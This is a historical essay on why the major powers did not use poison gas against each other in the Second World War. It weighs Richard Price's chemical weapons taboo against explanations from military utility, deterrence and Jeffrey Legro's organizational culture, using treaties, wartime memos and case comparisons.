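# Why was poison gas not used in the Second World War? Rival explanations to the chemical weapons taboo, and what they predict for AI

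## What is the chemical weapons taboo, and who disputes it?

The chemical weapons taboo is the widely shared conviction that no state may ever use poison gas in war. In international relations, a *norm* is a shared understanding of how actors of a given kind ought to behave, and a *taboo* is a norm so strong that breaking it brings shame whatever the gain. The Second World War is the case that most needs explaining. The major powers entered it with stocks of gas, and everybody expected a chemical war, as the political scientist Richard Price recalled in an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*. Japan did use gas in China, and Germany used it to murder people in the camps. But the Western Allies and the Axis powers never used it against each other's forces in battle, although they gave up almost every other restraint. Price argues that the taboo is an essential part of the explanation.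 His critics think that states held back because they expected to lose more than they would gain, or because their armies disliked the weapon.

### The treaties and their reservations

The first rule against gas weapons dates from 1899, before the weapons existed. At the Hague Peace Conference that year, a group of states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, bound the signatories only in wars among themselves, and stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

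In April 1915 the German army opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the enemy's trenches. The attack used no projectiles, so it did not violate the wording of the declaration. Gas shells followed, and both sides fired them until the armistice. The old rule still had some effect. The French and British at first forbade shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid, and the French released their phosgene shells for use only in February 1916, when Verdun looked close to falling, as Price (1995) notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*.

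After the First World War, the victors forbade Germany to make, own or import gas. In 1922, five of them met in Washington and agreed, in Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas, to give up chemical warfare among themselves. The treaty never took effect because France disliked the submarine clauses and refused to ratify it (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 opened the same ban to every state and added bacteriological warfare. This was the rule in force in 1939, and it left states free to develop, make and store gas. Its parties accepted the ban only "as between themselves", which made it a contract rather than an unconditional promise. Many of them, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, also joined with reservations that the ban would not bind them toward a state outside the Protocol, or toward an enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces,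 broke it. This left a ban on *first use*, meaning the use of gas before the enemy has used it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), all the great powers except the United States and Japan had ratified the Protocol before the war, and the United States ratified it in 1975.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, closed these gaps. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, or even to make or hold them, whatever an enemy does.

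### Price's genealogy of the ban

Crossbows, firearms and submarines all met with moral protest when they were new, but soldiers and governments got used to them. Price asks why this did not happen with gas. In the 1995 article and in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he argues that the answer is not simply that gas is more horrible than other weapons, since the men who had faced it disagreed about that. For the soldiers in Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front*, tanks embody the horror of war. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had inhaled gas at the front, later recommended it as more humane than conventional weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organization, called it one of the most humane weapons of all, as Price (2013) reports in *The World's Red Line*.

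Price looks for the source of chemical weapons' reputation in their history rather than in the weapons themselves. He uses *genealogy*, a method he takes from Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist assumes that the purpose a moral rule serves today reveals little about how it arose, and so traces the rule back through the quarrels, accidents and exercises of power that made one practice look normal and another unthinkable. Genealogy is a *constructivist* method, meaning that it studies how shared ideas shape what states take their interests to be. *Rationalists* take those interests as given and explain a state's behaviour by what it stands to gain or lose.

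The first of these accidents was the ban on gas shells agreed at The Hague in 1899. The delegates accepted it because no army had such shells, so nobody was giving anything up; Price calls the matter "almost a throwaway". But Price and Nina Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that the ban had large consequences, because diplomats in the 1920s could present each new ban as the repetition of an old one. Without the Hague Declaration, they would probably not have agreed on any.

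A ban on gas might not even have been discussed without the weapon's own supporters. After 1918 American and British chemical firms wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive demobilization, so both had reason to make gas sound terrible. In March 1921 the *New York Times* announced, based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas spread the same stories, so nobody challenged them, and the demand for a ban grew. By the end of 1926, as the Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, members of the Chemical Warfare Service were playing down the danger. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed public opposition to gas on hysteria and propaganda.

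A subcommittee of experts at the Washington conference had unanimously advised against a special rule for gas, but Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed a complete ban. Price and Tannenwald think he would have settled for less if the other delegations had resisted. The delegations did not resist because they thought the ban added nothing new and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare.

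The Geneva Protocol also came about indirectly. The conference of 1925 had met to regulate the arms trade, and the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas. States without a chemical industry would then have been unable to respond in kind to a neighbour that had one, so the military committee concluded that an export ban was worth little unless everyone also gave up using gas. The lawyers could not agree that international law forbade gas. On 5 June the American delegate, Theodore Burton, suggested taking the text of Article V from the unratified Washington treaty and opening it for all states to sign. The delegates signed the resulting protocol on 17 June.

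This record, which Zanders draws from the League of Nations' archives, supports what Price says about accidents. The lawyers' doubts are also compatible with his account. The Protocol's preamble describes gas as already condemned by "the general opinion of the civilized world" and already forbidden by treaty, although the Italian delegate had just told his colleagues that no such prohibition existed. The diplomats were partly inventing the tradition they appealed to, as Price argues. The motives of the weaker states fit his account less well. They wanted a universal ban because they feared being the only ones without gas, which a rationalist can easily explain. Price can reply that the United States pressed for the ban in 1922 and again in 1925, although its own naval advisers recognized that the country would lose a material advantage.

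Luck continued to help the taboo survive during the war. Price leaves open whether Britain would have used gas on a German army landing on its beaches, and whether Harry Truman, who did not seem to share Franklin Roosevelt's dislike of gas, would have used it if the Pacific campaign had lasted another year or two. Neither situation arose, so the taboo survived the war, and people later used its survival as an argument against gas. At a Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, a speaker remarked that gas must be especially reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it on the battlefield, though nobody in the room knew why he had not.

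### All or nothing, and for whom

The experts at Washington had wanted to treat gas like high explosive, lawful against troops and unlawful against cities. Hughes's text, and the Protocol after it, banned gas whatever the target. No comparable rule applied to submarines or bombers. People condemned those when they killed civilians or the shipwrecked, whereas gas caused an outcry even when it killed only soldiers. A government could always claim that it had bombed a legitimate target, but it had no such defence for using gas, so even one small gas attack would have been a visible breach.

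Price thinks the rule against gas also had an effect long before any battle. Roosevelt held that the United States was not supposed to use gas, so the services got little money for it, and a force that thinks it is worse equipped than its enemy hesitates to start a gas war. Price told BackStory that German commanders also thought they were worse equipped than their enemy.

The ban did not protect everyone equally. The Hague Declaration covered only the states that had joined it, and joining such agreements was one way for a state to prove that it belonged among the "civilized" nations. Price argues that this link made gas harder to use between industrial powers, where it would have marked the user as a barbarian, but easier to use on peoples whom those powers did not count as civilized. He and Tannenwald quote an Italian claim that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation,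 but it comes from a newspaper of July 1935, months before Italy invaded and used gas there, so it can hardly have been a defence of gas in particular. Britain's conduct is stronger evidence. In 1936 it sent diplomats to investigate a mere suggestion that gas might appear in the Spanish Civil War and to warn of grave consequences, but it stayed silent about reports of Japanese gas attacks in China. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas against Iran by saying, "You are living on a civilized continent."

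Price finds support for the taboo even in the breaches. In 1915 the Germans argued openly that gas was no crueller than shellfire, and Senator David Reed made much the same case when the Senate considered the Protocol. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then pleaded self-defence, and never called the weapon humane. Price infers that by the 1980s governments no longer disputed the core of the norm. That is a fair reading of what they said, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. Restraint among Europeans supports it, and so does the use of gas on Ethiopians, provided someone regarded them as uncivilized. Only a breach that the user did not try to excuse, or that other states ignored, would count against it. Iraq's attacks came close to the second case, since Price himself, writing on the blog *Duck of Minerva* in 2013, called the reaction to them "tepid". He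 adds that governments afterwards negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, so he thinks the episode strengthened the norm in the end.

### What Price claims

Price and Tannenwald call the stigma attached to gas "indispensable" to any account of its non-use. They consider the taboo a necessary condition, but not the "single, all-powerful" cause. They accept that threats of retaliation and unprepared armies also held states back, and in *The World's Red Line* Price grants that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler. To refute their account, a critic has to show that states would have refrained from using gas even if nobody had thought it shameful. Evidence that German generals were afraid of Allied gas doesn't show this.

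The claim is weaker than the word "indispensable" suggests. Price and Tannenwald write that without the stigma there was "the possibility or even the probability" that armies would have adopted gas as an ordinary weapon. On that wording, the taboo made restraint more likely, but armies might have held back without it. They also decline to say how much the taboo contributed relative to other causes, arguing that fear of gas carried such political weight only because the taboo had already set gas apart. Testing this would require studying weapons that never acquired a taboo, to see whether fear of retaliation restrained their use. Price and Tannenwald concede that they did not study such cases, but point out that the armies of 1914 never deterred each other from using machine guns.

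The norm of 1939 was also not a taboo in the full sense. States that kept stocks of gas and reserved the right to retaliate with it had promised not to use it first, but they did not think its use shameful in all circumstances. Price and Tannenwald partly concede this when they describe the weapons taboos as contested norms still in the making.

### The rival explanations

One rival view holds that gas lacked *military utility*, meaning that it added less to the chance of winning than the same effort spent on other weapons. Susan B. Martin studied American decisions about herbicides and irritant gases in Vietnam. She finds that norms influenced those decisions but that military utility was the dominant factor. This is what realists, who hold that states act on the balance of power, would expect.

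Another view is that each side held back because the other could retaliate with gas. This is *deterrence*, restraint produced by the threat of unacceptable consequences. The view implies that a state will use gas when gas would help and the victim cannot retaliate in kind.

Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that the armed services neglected gas because it did not fit their beliefs about the right way to fight. When war came, they were poorly prepared to start a chemical campaign and had little wish to.

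Military utility and deterrence are both rationalist explanations, since they take the state's interests as given and explain restraint by what the state would have gained or lost by using gas. Legro's explanation is harder to classify. Like Price, he explains restraint by ideas, but these are the ideas particular armies and air forces had about how to fight, and a service could hold them without caring what international society thought of gas. Price and Tannenwald doubt that these ideas would have prevented the use of gas without the stigma against it.

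## Did states refrain because gas was useless or because they feared retaliation?

People often conflate the two rationalist explanations, which differ on whether gas was worth using at all. Let *g* be what a state gains by using gas first, compared with fighting on by conventional means, if the enemy does not retaliate with gas. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy does retaliate with gas, and *c* the damage this would do. First use is worthwhile when *g* is greater than *p* × *c*. On the utility claim, *g* is zero or negative, so a state would not use gas even if nobody could retaliate. On the deterrence claim, *g* is positive but smaller than *p* × *c*, so a state would use gas once the threat of retaliation disappeared.

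Both claims predict restraint between two well-armed powers, so to compare them we need cases where the victim could not retaliate. These cases still need careful interpretation because *g* depends on the victim. Gas works best on troops without masks, and a country that cannot supply masks can seldom make gas either, so an attack on such a country fits both claims. But if a state believes that gas would help, has little retaliation to fear and still abstains, neither claim explains why.

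### The case that gas was not worth using

In the 2020 ACOUP blog essay *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, the historian Bret Devereaux argues at length that states refrained from using gas because it was of little use to them. He starts from what the political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the "modern system", a way of fighting that grew out of the First World War. Troops survive heavy fire by hiding and spreading out, and they attack by moving quickly around the enemy's strong points. Gas hinders this way of fighting. Mustard gas stays on the ground, so an attacker who uses it contaminates the land he wants to cross. Nerve agents such as sarin disperse faster, but they are expensive and most do not keep long in storage.

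Devereaux, citing the biologist Matthew Meselson, further argues that it is much easier to protect people against gas than against the same amount of explosive. He puts the price of a modern military mask at about $270 and a protective suit at about $200, compared with about $700 for a soldier's rifle, but no mask can protect a soldier from a one-ton bomb. Armies also need enormous quantities of gas. When a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 12 people, even though conditions were close to ideal for an attacker.

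Some people already doubted the military value of gas during the war. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War* pointed out that mustard gas would have slowed the Germans' own advance. According to the historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985), Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, thought that no gas matched high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound".

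On this theory, the obvious exceptions, Iraq in the 1980s and Syria in its civil war, used gas because neither their armies nor their opponents' could fight in the modern way. Devereaux's best evidence is that the great powers have been destroying their chemical weapons, while many of them refuse to give up landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. He argues that if morality were the reason, they would have given up those weapons too.

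By the end of the Second World War, the two sides had stockpiled about half a million tons of chemical weapons, five times what armies had used in the First World War, according to von Hippel (2022). A government that was sure gas was useless would not have feared the enemy's gas, so it would not have needed a stockpile even as a deterrent. Governments were therefore at least unsure whether gas was useless.

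Legro also finds that the use of gas was still rising in 1918, and that British reviews and trials of 1939 rated it highly. Von Hippel notes that a quarter of all artillery shells contained chemicals by the end of the First World War. Gas caused about a quarter of the 272,000 American injuries, according to *Chemical Weapons* (2006), a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Jonathan Tucker's history of the subject. Bullets caused some of the other injuries, so gas shells seem to have been at least as good as explosive ones at putting men out of action, though much less likely to kill them. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different armies, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that gas was plainly inferior.

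Gas also looked more useful in some situations than averages suggest. In June 1940 Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed spraying German troops with gas if they landed in Britain, whether or not Germany had used it. In extracts from the British files printed by the Herald, he argued that men crowded on a beach would be "a splendid target" and that gas would probably affect more of them than explosives. The Director of Home Defence replied that Britain would gain only a "minor tactical surprise", while losing the moral advantage of keeping its word and suffering retaliation on a crowded island. Dill's chief of staff wrote that some people would "begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won".

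Winston Churchill took Dill's side, and the air force prepared twelve squadrons to spray the beaches. But by late September he was directing that "we should never begin, but we must be able to reply", according to the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940).

Price and Tannenwald dispute the claim that states refrained because gas was useless. They argue that soldiers never agreed on its value and that armed forces often judged it favourably. The record supports this. For a fast advance across open country, *g* was probably negative, which may be enough to explain why Germany did not use gas in 1940 and 1941. But many competent officers thought it was positive for a defended beach or a cave.

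The war in Ukraine is a more recent test. It has settled into trenches and slow advances, where gas should be more useful. Most of the evidence concerns tear gas, which Devereaux leaves out of his argument. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it for policing but forbids it as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Convention, reported in November 2024 and again in 2025 that samples from Ukrainian front-line positions contained the tear gas CS. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that can kill in enclosed spaces. They said Russian troops used it to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

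These reports suggest that even a weak agent can be worth using against men in trenches. They did not mention mustard gas or nerve agents. Fear of retaliation in kind cannot explain this absence, since Ukraine has no declared chemical arsenal. The claim that gas is useless can explain it, but so can the likely reaction of other governments, and Russia says it has destroyed its stockpile.

### What Hitler and Churchill calculated

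Germany had a weapon that the Allies lacked. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at I.G. Farben, was looking for insecticides when he found tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents kill through the skin as well as the lungs. On 15 May 1943 Otto Ambros, another I.G. Farben chemist, briefed Hitler on the supply of gas. He described the meeting after the war to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. He said that Germany had not met even half of the General Staff's requirements for most types of gas. When Hitler asked what the other side was doing, Ambros answered that countries with plenty of ethylene could probably make more mustard gas. Hitler said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun, but Ambros told him that it was probably known abroad and that other countries could soon make far more of it than Germany.

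He was wrong, because the Allies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany had any. Von Hippel suggests the mistake may have arisen because German chemists noticed that American journals had stopped publishing certain research and concluded that it concerned nerve gas. The censors were actually holding back work on the insecticide DDT.

Ambros's warning to Hitler is the most striking evidence for the deterrence claim, because it shows that an imaginary arsenal could deter as well as a real one. But the account comes largely from Ambros, who was on trial and had good reason to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of using gas. Much of the popular version comes from the memoirs of the armaments minister Albert Speer, whom HistoryNet cites. Speer also had a reputation to repair. Ambros testified, too, that Hitler did not want to use gas, although Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann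 and Robert Ley did. If that is true, Ambros's warning may have changed little. Utility mattered as well. German experts concluded that a chemical warhead would add little to the destruction and terror of the V-2 rocket.

Churchill was sure that only fear of retaliation had kept Germany from using gas. On 6 July 1944, as German flying bombs fell on London, he sent his chief military assistant, General Ismay, a memo asking for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. The Germans had not used it against the Normandy landings, he wrote, though it would have greatly hindered them. He thought Britain had less to fear from retaliation because it could drop perhaps twenty tons of gas for each German ton, and German bombers would suffer heavy losses trying to reply. He dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts.

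The military planners advised against it, arguing that gas attacks would not be decisive and would take aircraft away from the more effective bombing of German industry and cities. They also thought Germany would probably retaliate against England, and might use gas elsewhere in Europe or on Allied prisoners. Churchill was not convinced but gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

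In *Churchill and Gas* (2013), Julian Lewis, a British member of parliament who wrote a study of military planning in the 1940s, concludes from this exchange that mutual deterrence was "entirely" responsible for the restraint on both sides. He points out that the planners' report left out all moral considerations. But a report that sets morality aside from the start cannot show that morality had no effect. The planners also did not rely on deterrence alone, since their point about aircraft is about utility and would hold even if Germany had no gas.

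In his minute, Churchill said he would use gas only if it was a matter of "life or death" or would shorten the war by a year. For an ordinary weapon, it would have been enough for the gain to exceed the expected harm from retaliation. He may have set the threshold so high because that harm was uncertain. Even so, he said that everybody bombed cities "as a matter of course", and despite his impatience with moralists, he clearly did not think of gas that way.

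### Enemies who could not retaliate

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, as the deterrence claim predicts. Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas, and the League of Nations could not agree on a response, so Italy was not punished for using it. But Ethiopian soldiers also had little protection, so gas was more useful against them than against a European army. The case fits the utility claim equally well, and it fits Price's view that the taboo was weaker outside the "civilized" world.

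Japan's use of gas in China is more complicated, because a third country offered to retaliate for the victim. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued, the United States would respond "in kind and in full measure". Churchill had made a similar promise on behalf of the Soviet Union a month earlier. Roosevelt kept receiving reports of scattered attacks in China, but he and his advisers attributed them to local commanders, and he did not carry out the threat. Richard Overy's *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, adds that the Allies had no firm evidence of the attacks at the time. So *p* was low in China but not zero, and Japan used gas there on a limited scale, roughly as the deterrence claim predicts, though nobody can say how much more Japan would have used without the warning.

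The Pacific war is the hardest case for both explanations. Price and Tannenwald say that the United States did not use gas there even though it faced no threat of retaliation and gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. The United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, and Japan about 7,500. American generals also thought gas would be useful. In December 1943, after American forces had suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at Tarawa, William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked for permission to use it. In 1945 General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa and then on Japan itself, and Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use it at once. Time reported that military thinkers agreed gas would save Allied lives in attacks on caves.

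But Price and Tannenwald understate the threat of retaliation. The Army turned Porter down because Germany might have retaliated against the coming landings in France. Marshall later said that the main obstacle to using gas at Okinawa was British fear that Germany would use it in the last weeks of the war. The real test therefore covers only the fourteen weeks between Germany's surrender in May and Japan's in August. In June the Army's planners argued for using gas, and they expected only limited retaliation from Japan, mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. By their estimates *g* was positive and *p* × *c* was small, at least for Americans, yet the United States did not use gas.

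Rationalists have several replies. One is that gas was awkward to transport and deliver. Bernstein acknowledges this in *Poison Gas*, but adds that Marshall and MacArthur did not seem worried by it, perhaps because they planned to drop the gas from the air. A better reply is that there was no major ground assault to support for most of the fourteen weeks, since the fighting on Okinawa ended in June and the invasion of Japan was not due until November. Allies also mattered, because the planners wanted President Truman to raise the subject with Stalin and then with Chiang Kai-shek, whose people would have suffered much of the retaliation.

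The remaining explanation is Roosevelt's policy. In June 1943 he promised that the United States would under no circumstances use gas first. When Marshall circulated his plan in June 1945, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, cited this promise in reply. Accounts differ on whether Marshall took the idea to Truman, but in both, Roosevelt's promise was an obstacle. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*, Marshall had asked Truman for approval in May, and Truman refused because of Roosevelt's policy. Bernstein thinks Marshall apparently never asked him.

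A rationalist can account for the promise by adding a term to the model, *k*, for the damage to a government's reputation at home and abroad if it uses gas first. Using gas first then benefits a government only when *g* is greater than *p* × *c* + *k*. This is a fair amendment, but it concedes much of Price's argument, because *k* exists only if people think gas is worse than other weapons. Marshall argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and American troops were already using both without comparable damage to their government's reputation. Truman could have claimed that Japan had used gas first, a lie he would not have needed to justify a new kind of explosive, but an Army report warned that the claim was unlikely to be believed for long.

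The same evidence shows the limits of the norm. After Tarawa, about three quarters of Americans opposed using gas first, but by mid-1945 support had risen to nearly 40 per cent. A taboo in the strict sense would not have weakened as casualties rose. Bernstein, like Price, thinks Truman might have agreed to use gas if the war had gone on.

### Why fear gas more than fire?

Price and Tannenwald's main objection to the deterrence claim is about *c*. They ask why governments dreaded retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs or submarine attacks on civilian ships. Britain had given its civilians gas masks, but nobody could protect them from a firestorm. Overy, who raises the same puzzle, notes that American bombers killed about 80,000 people in Tokyo in a single night. Each side bombed the other's cities knowing that its own could be bombed, so if fear of retaliation prevented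 the use of gas, it should have prevented bombing too. Price and Tannenwald answer that the taboo had already set gas apart from other weapons.

A rationalist can answer by combining the two claims. The choice depends on how *c* compares with *g*, and air forces hoped for far more from bombing than from gas. Suppose a government expected to gain 10 and lose 5 from bombing, and to gain 2 and lose 3 from gas. It would then bomb but not use gas, even though it feared the enemy's bombs more than its gas. This explanation requires no taboo, and it fits the advice Churchill received in 1944. It also explains why the American air force, which had better uses for its aircraft, turned down a plan to spray Japanese rice fields with mustard gas.

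States may also have held back partly because even a small gas attack would have visibly broken the rule against gas. Each side could refrain as long as the other did, without thinking gas especially wicked. This explanation depends on a shared norm, which diplomats had supplied in the 1920s, but not on a taboo.

Fear of retaliation could still have mattered despite this objection. Planners in London and Washington plainly felt it, and Hitler probably did too. But deterrence alone cannot explain the restraint, because we would still need to know either why *g* was small or why gas was treated differently from other weapons. The combined explanation works only if *g* really was small, and the people who judged it small had little experience with gas. Officers who have hardly trained with a weapon are unlikely to find much use for it, and until the mid-1930s the Chemical Warfare Service received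 only about $1.5 million a year and had about 500 Army personnel.

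## Did armies neglect gas because it did not fit their way of fighting?

A branch that small had little chance of persuading the rest of the American army to plan around gas. Jeffrey Legro traces similar neglect in other countries to *organizational culture*, meaning the dominant beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight. If an army believes in winning by rapid attack, it trains and equips itself for that and comes to regard gas as a nuisance, even where gas might help.

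### Comparing gas with submarines and bombers

Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all did not use gas against each other, so studying gas alone offers little to compare. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 1995) compares it with submarine attacks on civilian ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also condemned as barbarous. States tried to limit all three, but only the limit on gas lasted.

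*Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 1996) reduces the comparison to eight cases, each of them one country deciding about one kind of warfare. The "two-step" is that states first work out what they want and only then deal with the other side. A limit survives unless one side wants to escalate. Legro thinks what states wanted decided the outcome, whereas many theories of cooperation take that as given and concentrate on how states deal with each other. Germany wanted to escalate at sea and Britain in the air, but neither they nor the Soviet Union wanted to start a gas war.

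Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, judges a norm's *robustness* by how clear it is (specificity), how long it has lasted and survived violations (durability), and how widely states accept it (concordance). He measures norms and cultures before the war and governments' preferences during it. This avoids the circular argument of calling a norm strong because states obeyed it, then using its strength to explain why they obeyed.

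He rates the submarine rules high. A protocol of 1936, which Germany had joined, forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before bringing the passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. He rates the norm against gas medium, because the Geneva Protocol was fairly clear, but Italy had broken it in Ethiopia, and the United States and Japan had not ratified it. He rates the norm against bombing low, because governments had failed to agree on rules for it. If the strength of the norm had decided the outcome, the submarine rules should have held best, but they collapsed within months.

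### How the German navy got its way

When the war began, Germany had 26 ocean-going submarines, and its naval planners thought they needed about 300 to defeat Britain. A force that small could not cut off British supplies, while sinking ships without warning might bring the United States into the war, as it had in 1917. A government weighing risks and benefits would have waited, and Hitler at first told the navy to obey the rules. But the navy kept asking for exceptions, first for ships that used their radios and then for ships sailing without lights, until it was free to wage unrestricted submarine warfare.

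Legro explains such results by what a service does in peacetime. Its beliefs about how to fight determine what it rehearses in exercises and which intelligence it takes seriously, and guide its budget and war plans. When a political leader has to choose, the advice, plans and equipment all favour the same option. For example, the German navy remembered how close its submarines had come to starving Britain in 1917 and saw them as a weapon against trade, while British admirals saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet.

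How much these beliefs shape national policy depends on the service's *organizational salience*. A service influences the government most when it has a monopoly on expertise, the issue is complex and there is little time to decide. Submarine warfare meets these conditions well, because few politicians could judge whether a submarine could safely surface to search a ship.

The navy's spending also weakens the example. If culture guides budgets, a navy devoted to submarine warfare should have owned more than 26 suitable boats. Its big building plan of January 1939 gave priority to battleships instead.

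### The scores

The following count, based on the summary chart in the 1996 article, shows how often each theory predicted what a government wanted.

| Case | Norms predict | Culture predicts | The government wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines | restraint | escalation | escalation |
| British submarines | restraint | restraint | restraint |
| American submarines | restraint | restraint | escalation |
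| German bombing | escalation | restraint | restraint |
| British bombing | escalation | escalation | escalation |
| German gas | mixed | restraint | restraint |
| British gas | mixed | restraint | restraint |
| Soviet gas | mixed | restraint | restraint |

Culture correctly predicts 7 of the 8 cases. Norms score 3.5, because a medium rating counts as half right when the state holds back. Realism scores 3. In this test, realism means that a state uses a weapon when it brings a relative advantage or when the state's survival is at stake. Culture fails only for the American navy, which had trained its submarines to hunt warships but ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

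Legro's best evidence comes from countries that faced the same rule but wanted different things. The Royal Air Force believed that bombers could win a war by attacking the enemy's industry and morale, whereas the German air force had prepared mainly to support the army. A norm that applied equally to both countries cannot explain why they differed. Legro's coding of Germany as restrained is debatable, though, because German aircraft had bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam before the air war against British cities began. "Restraint" therefore describes Germany's policy toward Britain rather than its general conduct.

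### Three armies that held back

The German army fits the theory well. It wanted short wars of movement, and its officers associated gas with trench warfare. It kept the same attitude after 1943, when it was mostly defending and mustard gas would have suited it better. Generals who judged gas only by its usefulness should have become more interested in it then. But by that time the Allies controlled the air and could have retaliated heavily, so the army may have avoided gas out of fear rather than distaste.

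The British army did not seriously prepare to start a gas war, despite the favourable assessments of 1939. Legro's theory can explain this, because good test results do little to make a service prepare to use a weapon it does not want. The planners' advice to Churchill in 1944 also fits the theory, since they were committed to ordinary bombing. The summer of 1940 fits badly, because the head of the army wanted to use gas against an invasion and Churchill backed him. Legro nevertheless codes Britain as wanting restraint. Coding it as mixed would lower the score for culture to 6.5 and raise the score for norms to 4.

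The Soviet case is the hardest for realism to explain. In 1941 the country was losing whole armies and might not have survived, which is when realism predicts that a state will use every weapon it has. The Soviet Union had prepared for chemical warfare but did not use gas. Legro argues that the Red Army focused on attack and had not made gas part of how it meant to fight. The Soviets may also have feared a gas war. Churchill's promise in 1942 to retaliate for a gas attack on the Soviet Union makes sense only if the Allies took that danger seriously, and a state that expects to suffer more than its enemy in a gas war has good reason not to start one.

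Legro answers that states feared reciprocal escalation in submarine warfare, bombing and gas warfare alike, so this fear cannot explain why they held back only from using gas. His argument would be decisive if the fear had been equally strong in all three cases, but Germany had less to fear at sea. Britain depended on imports, while the British blockade was already cutting off Germany's overseas trade, so Germany had little left to lose if Britain replied in kind. Bombing is a better comparison because both countries had crowded cities within reach of enemy aircraft, and fear of retaliation did not stop them from bombing each other's cities.

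Marion Girard Dorsey's recent history of Allied policy gives retaliation a larger role than Legro does. According to the review in EuropeNow, the use of chemical weapons was "never far below the surface of Western strategy", and enemy use was always going to be the trigger. This suggests that the Allies did not neglect gas. Legro can reply that preparing to answer a gas attack is different from wanting to make one, but the distinction is weaker than it looks, since stocks and aircraft meant for retaliation could also have been used to strike first.

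### How much depends on the ratings

The low score for norms depends a good deal on the medium rating for the gas norm. The norm was rated medium partly because two great powers had not joined the Geneva Protocol, but all three countries in the gas cases had. Rating it high would turn three half matches into full ones and raise the score for norms from 3.5 to 5.

The high rating for the submarine norm is also open to doubt. Germany had ignored similar rules in the First World War, the protocol was only three years old in 1939, and lawyers disagreed about merchant ships that carried guns. If the submarine norm is also rated low, the score rises to 6, one point below the score for culture. A medium rating gives 5.5.

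Such changes are easy to suggest once the outcome is known, and Legro relied on pre-war evidence to guard against this. The higher rating for gas is still defensible on what people knew in 1939. The low rating for submarines is harder to defend, because so many states had accepted the protocol. Whatever the ratings, a theory that makes a single prediction for each weapon can score at most 6, because Britain and Germany wanted different things both at sea and in the air, so culture keeps a small advantage.

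The gas cases contribute little to that advantage. The prediction and the outcome are the same in all three, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Without them, culture is right in 4 of the 5 remaining cases and norms in 2. The argument that culture prevented gas warfare is therefore based largely on what happened with submarines and bombers.

Legro left out the United States against Japan, the gas case in which retaliation mattered least by the end of the war. Including it would probably have added another case that fit his cultural theory, because the American army had neglected gas and the country never used it. But the theory would have explained that outcome wrongly. It holds that soldiers' habits shape what politicians want, yet by 1945 the army's leaders had come to favor gas and Roosevelt's policy still prevented them from using it.

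### Did the taboo cause the neglect?

Price agrees that armies were unprepared for gas, but asks why. Frederic Brown, an American army officer, argued in *Chemical Warfare* (1968) that armies never assimilated gas, meaning they never made it a normal part of their doctrine, training and supply. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price quotes a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that similarly mentions the "institutional and psychological disturbances" that accepting gas as a weapon would have caused.

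Price thinks the taboo helped prevent armies from assimilating gas. He notes that legal restraints were at least partly responsible for the low priority of gas in Germany, citing an account by Hans Fischer and a Dr. Wirth in a 1956 US Chemical Corps history. For Britain, he draws on Paul Harris's study of the country's preparations between 1935 and 1939.

If Price is right, Legro's test underestimates the effect of norms, because it attributes to culture something the norm helped produce. It would be like comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs and concluding that smoking is harmless.

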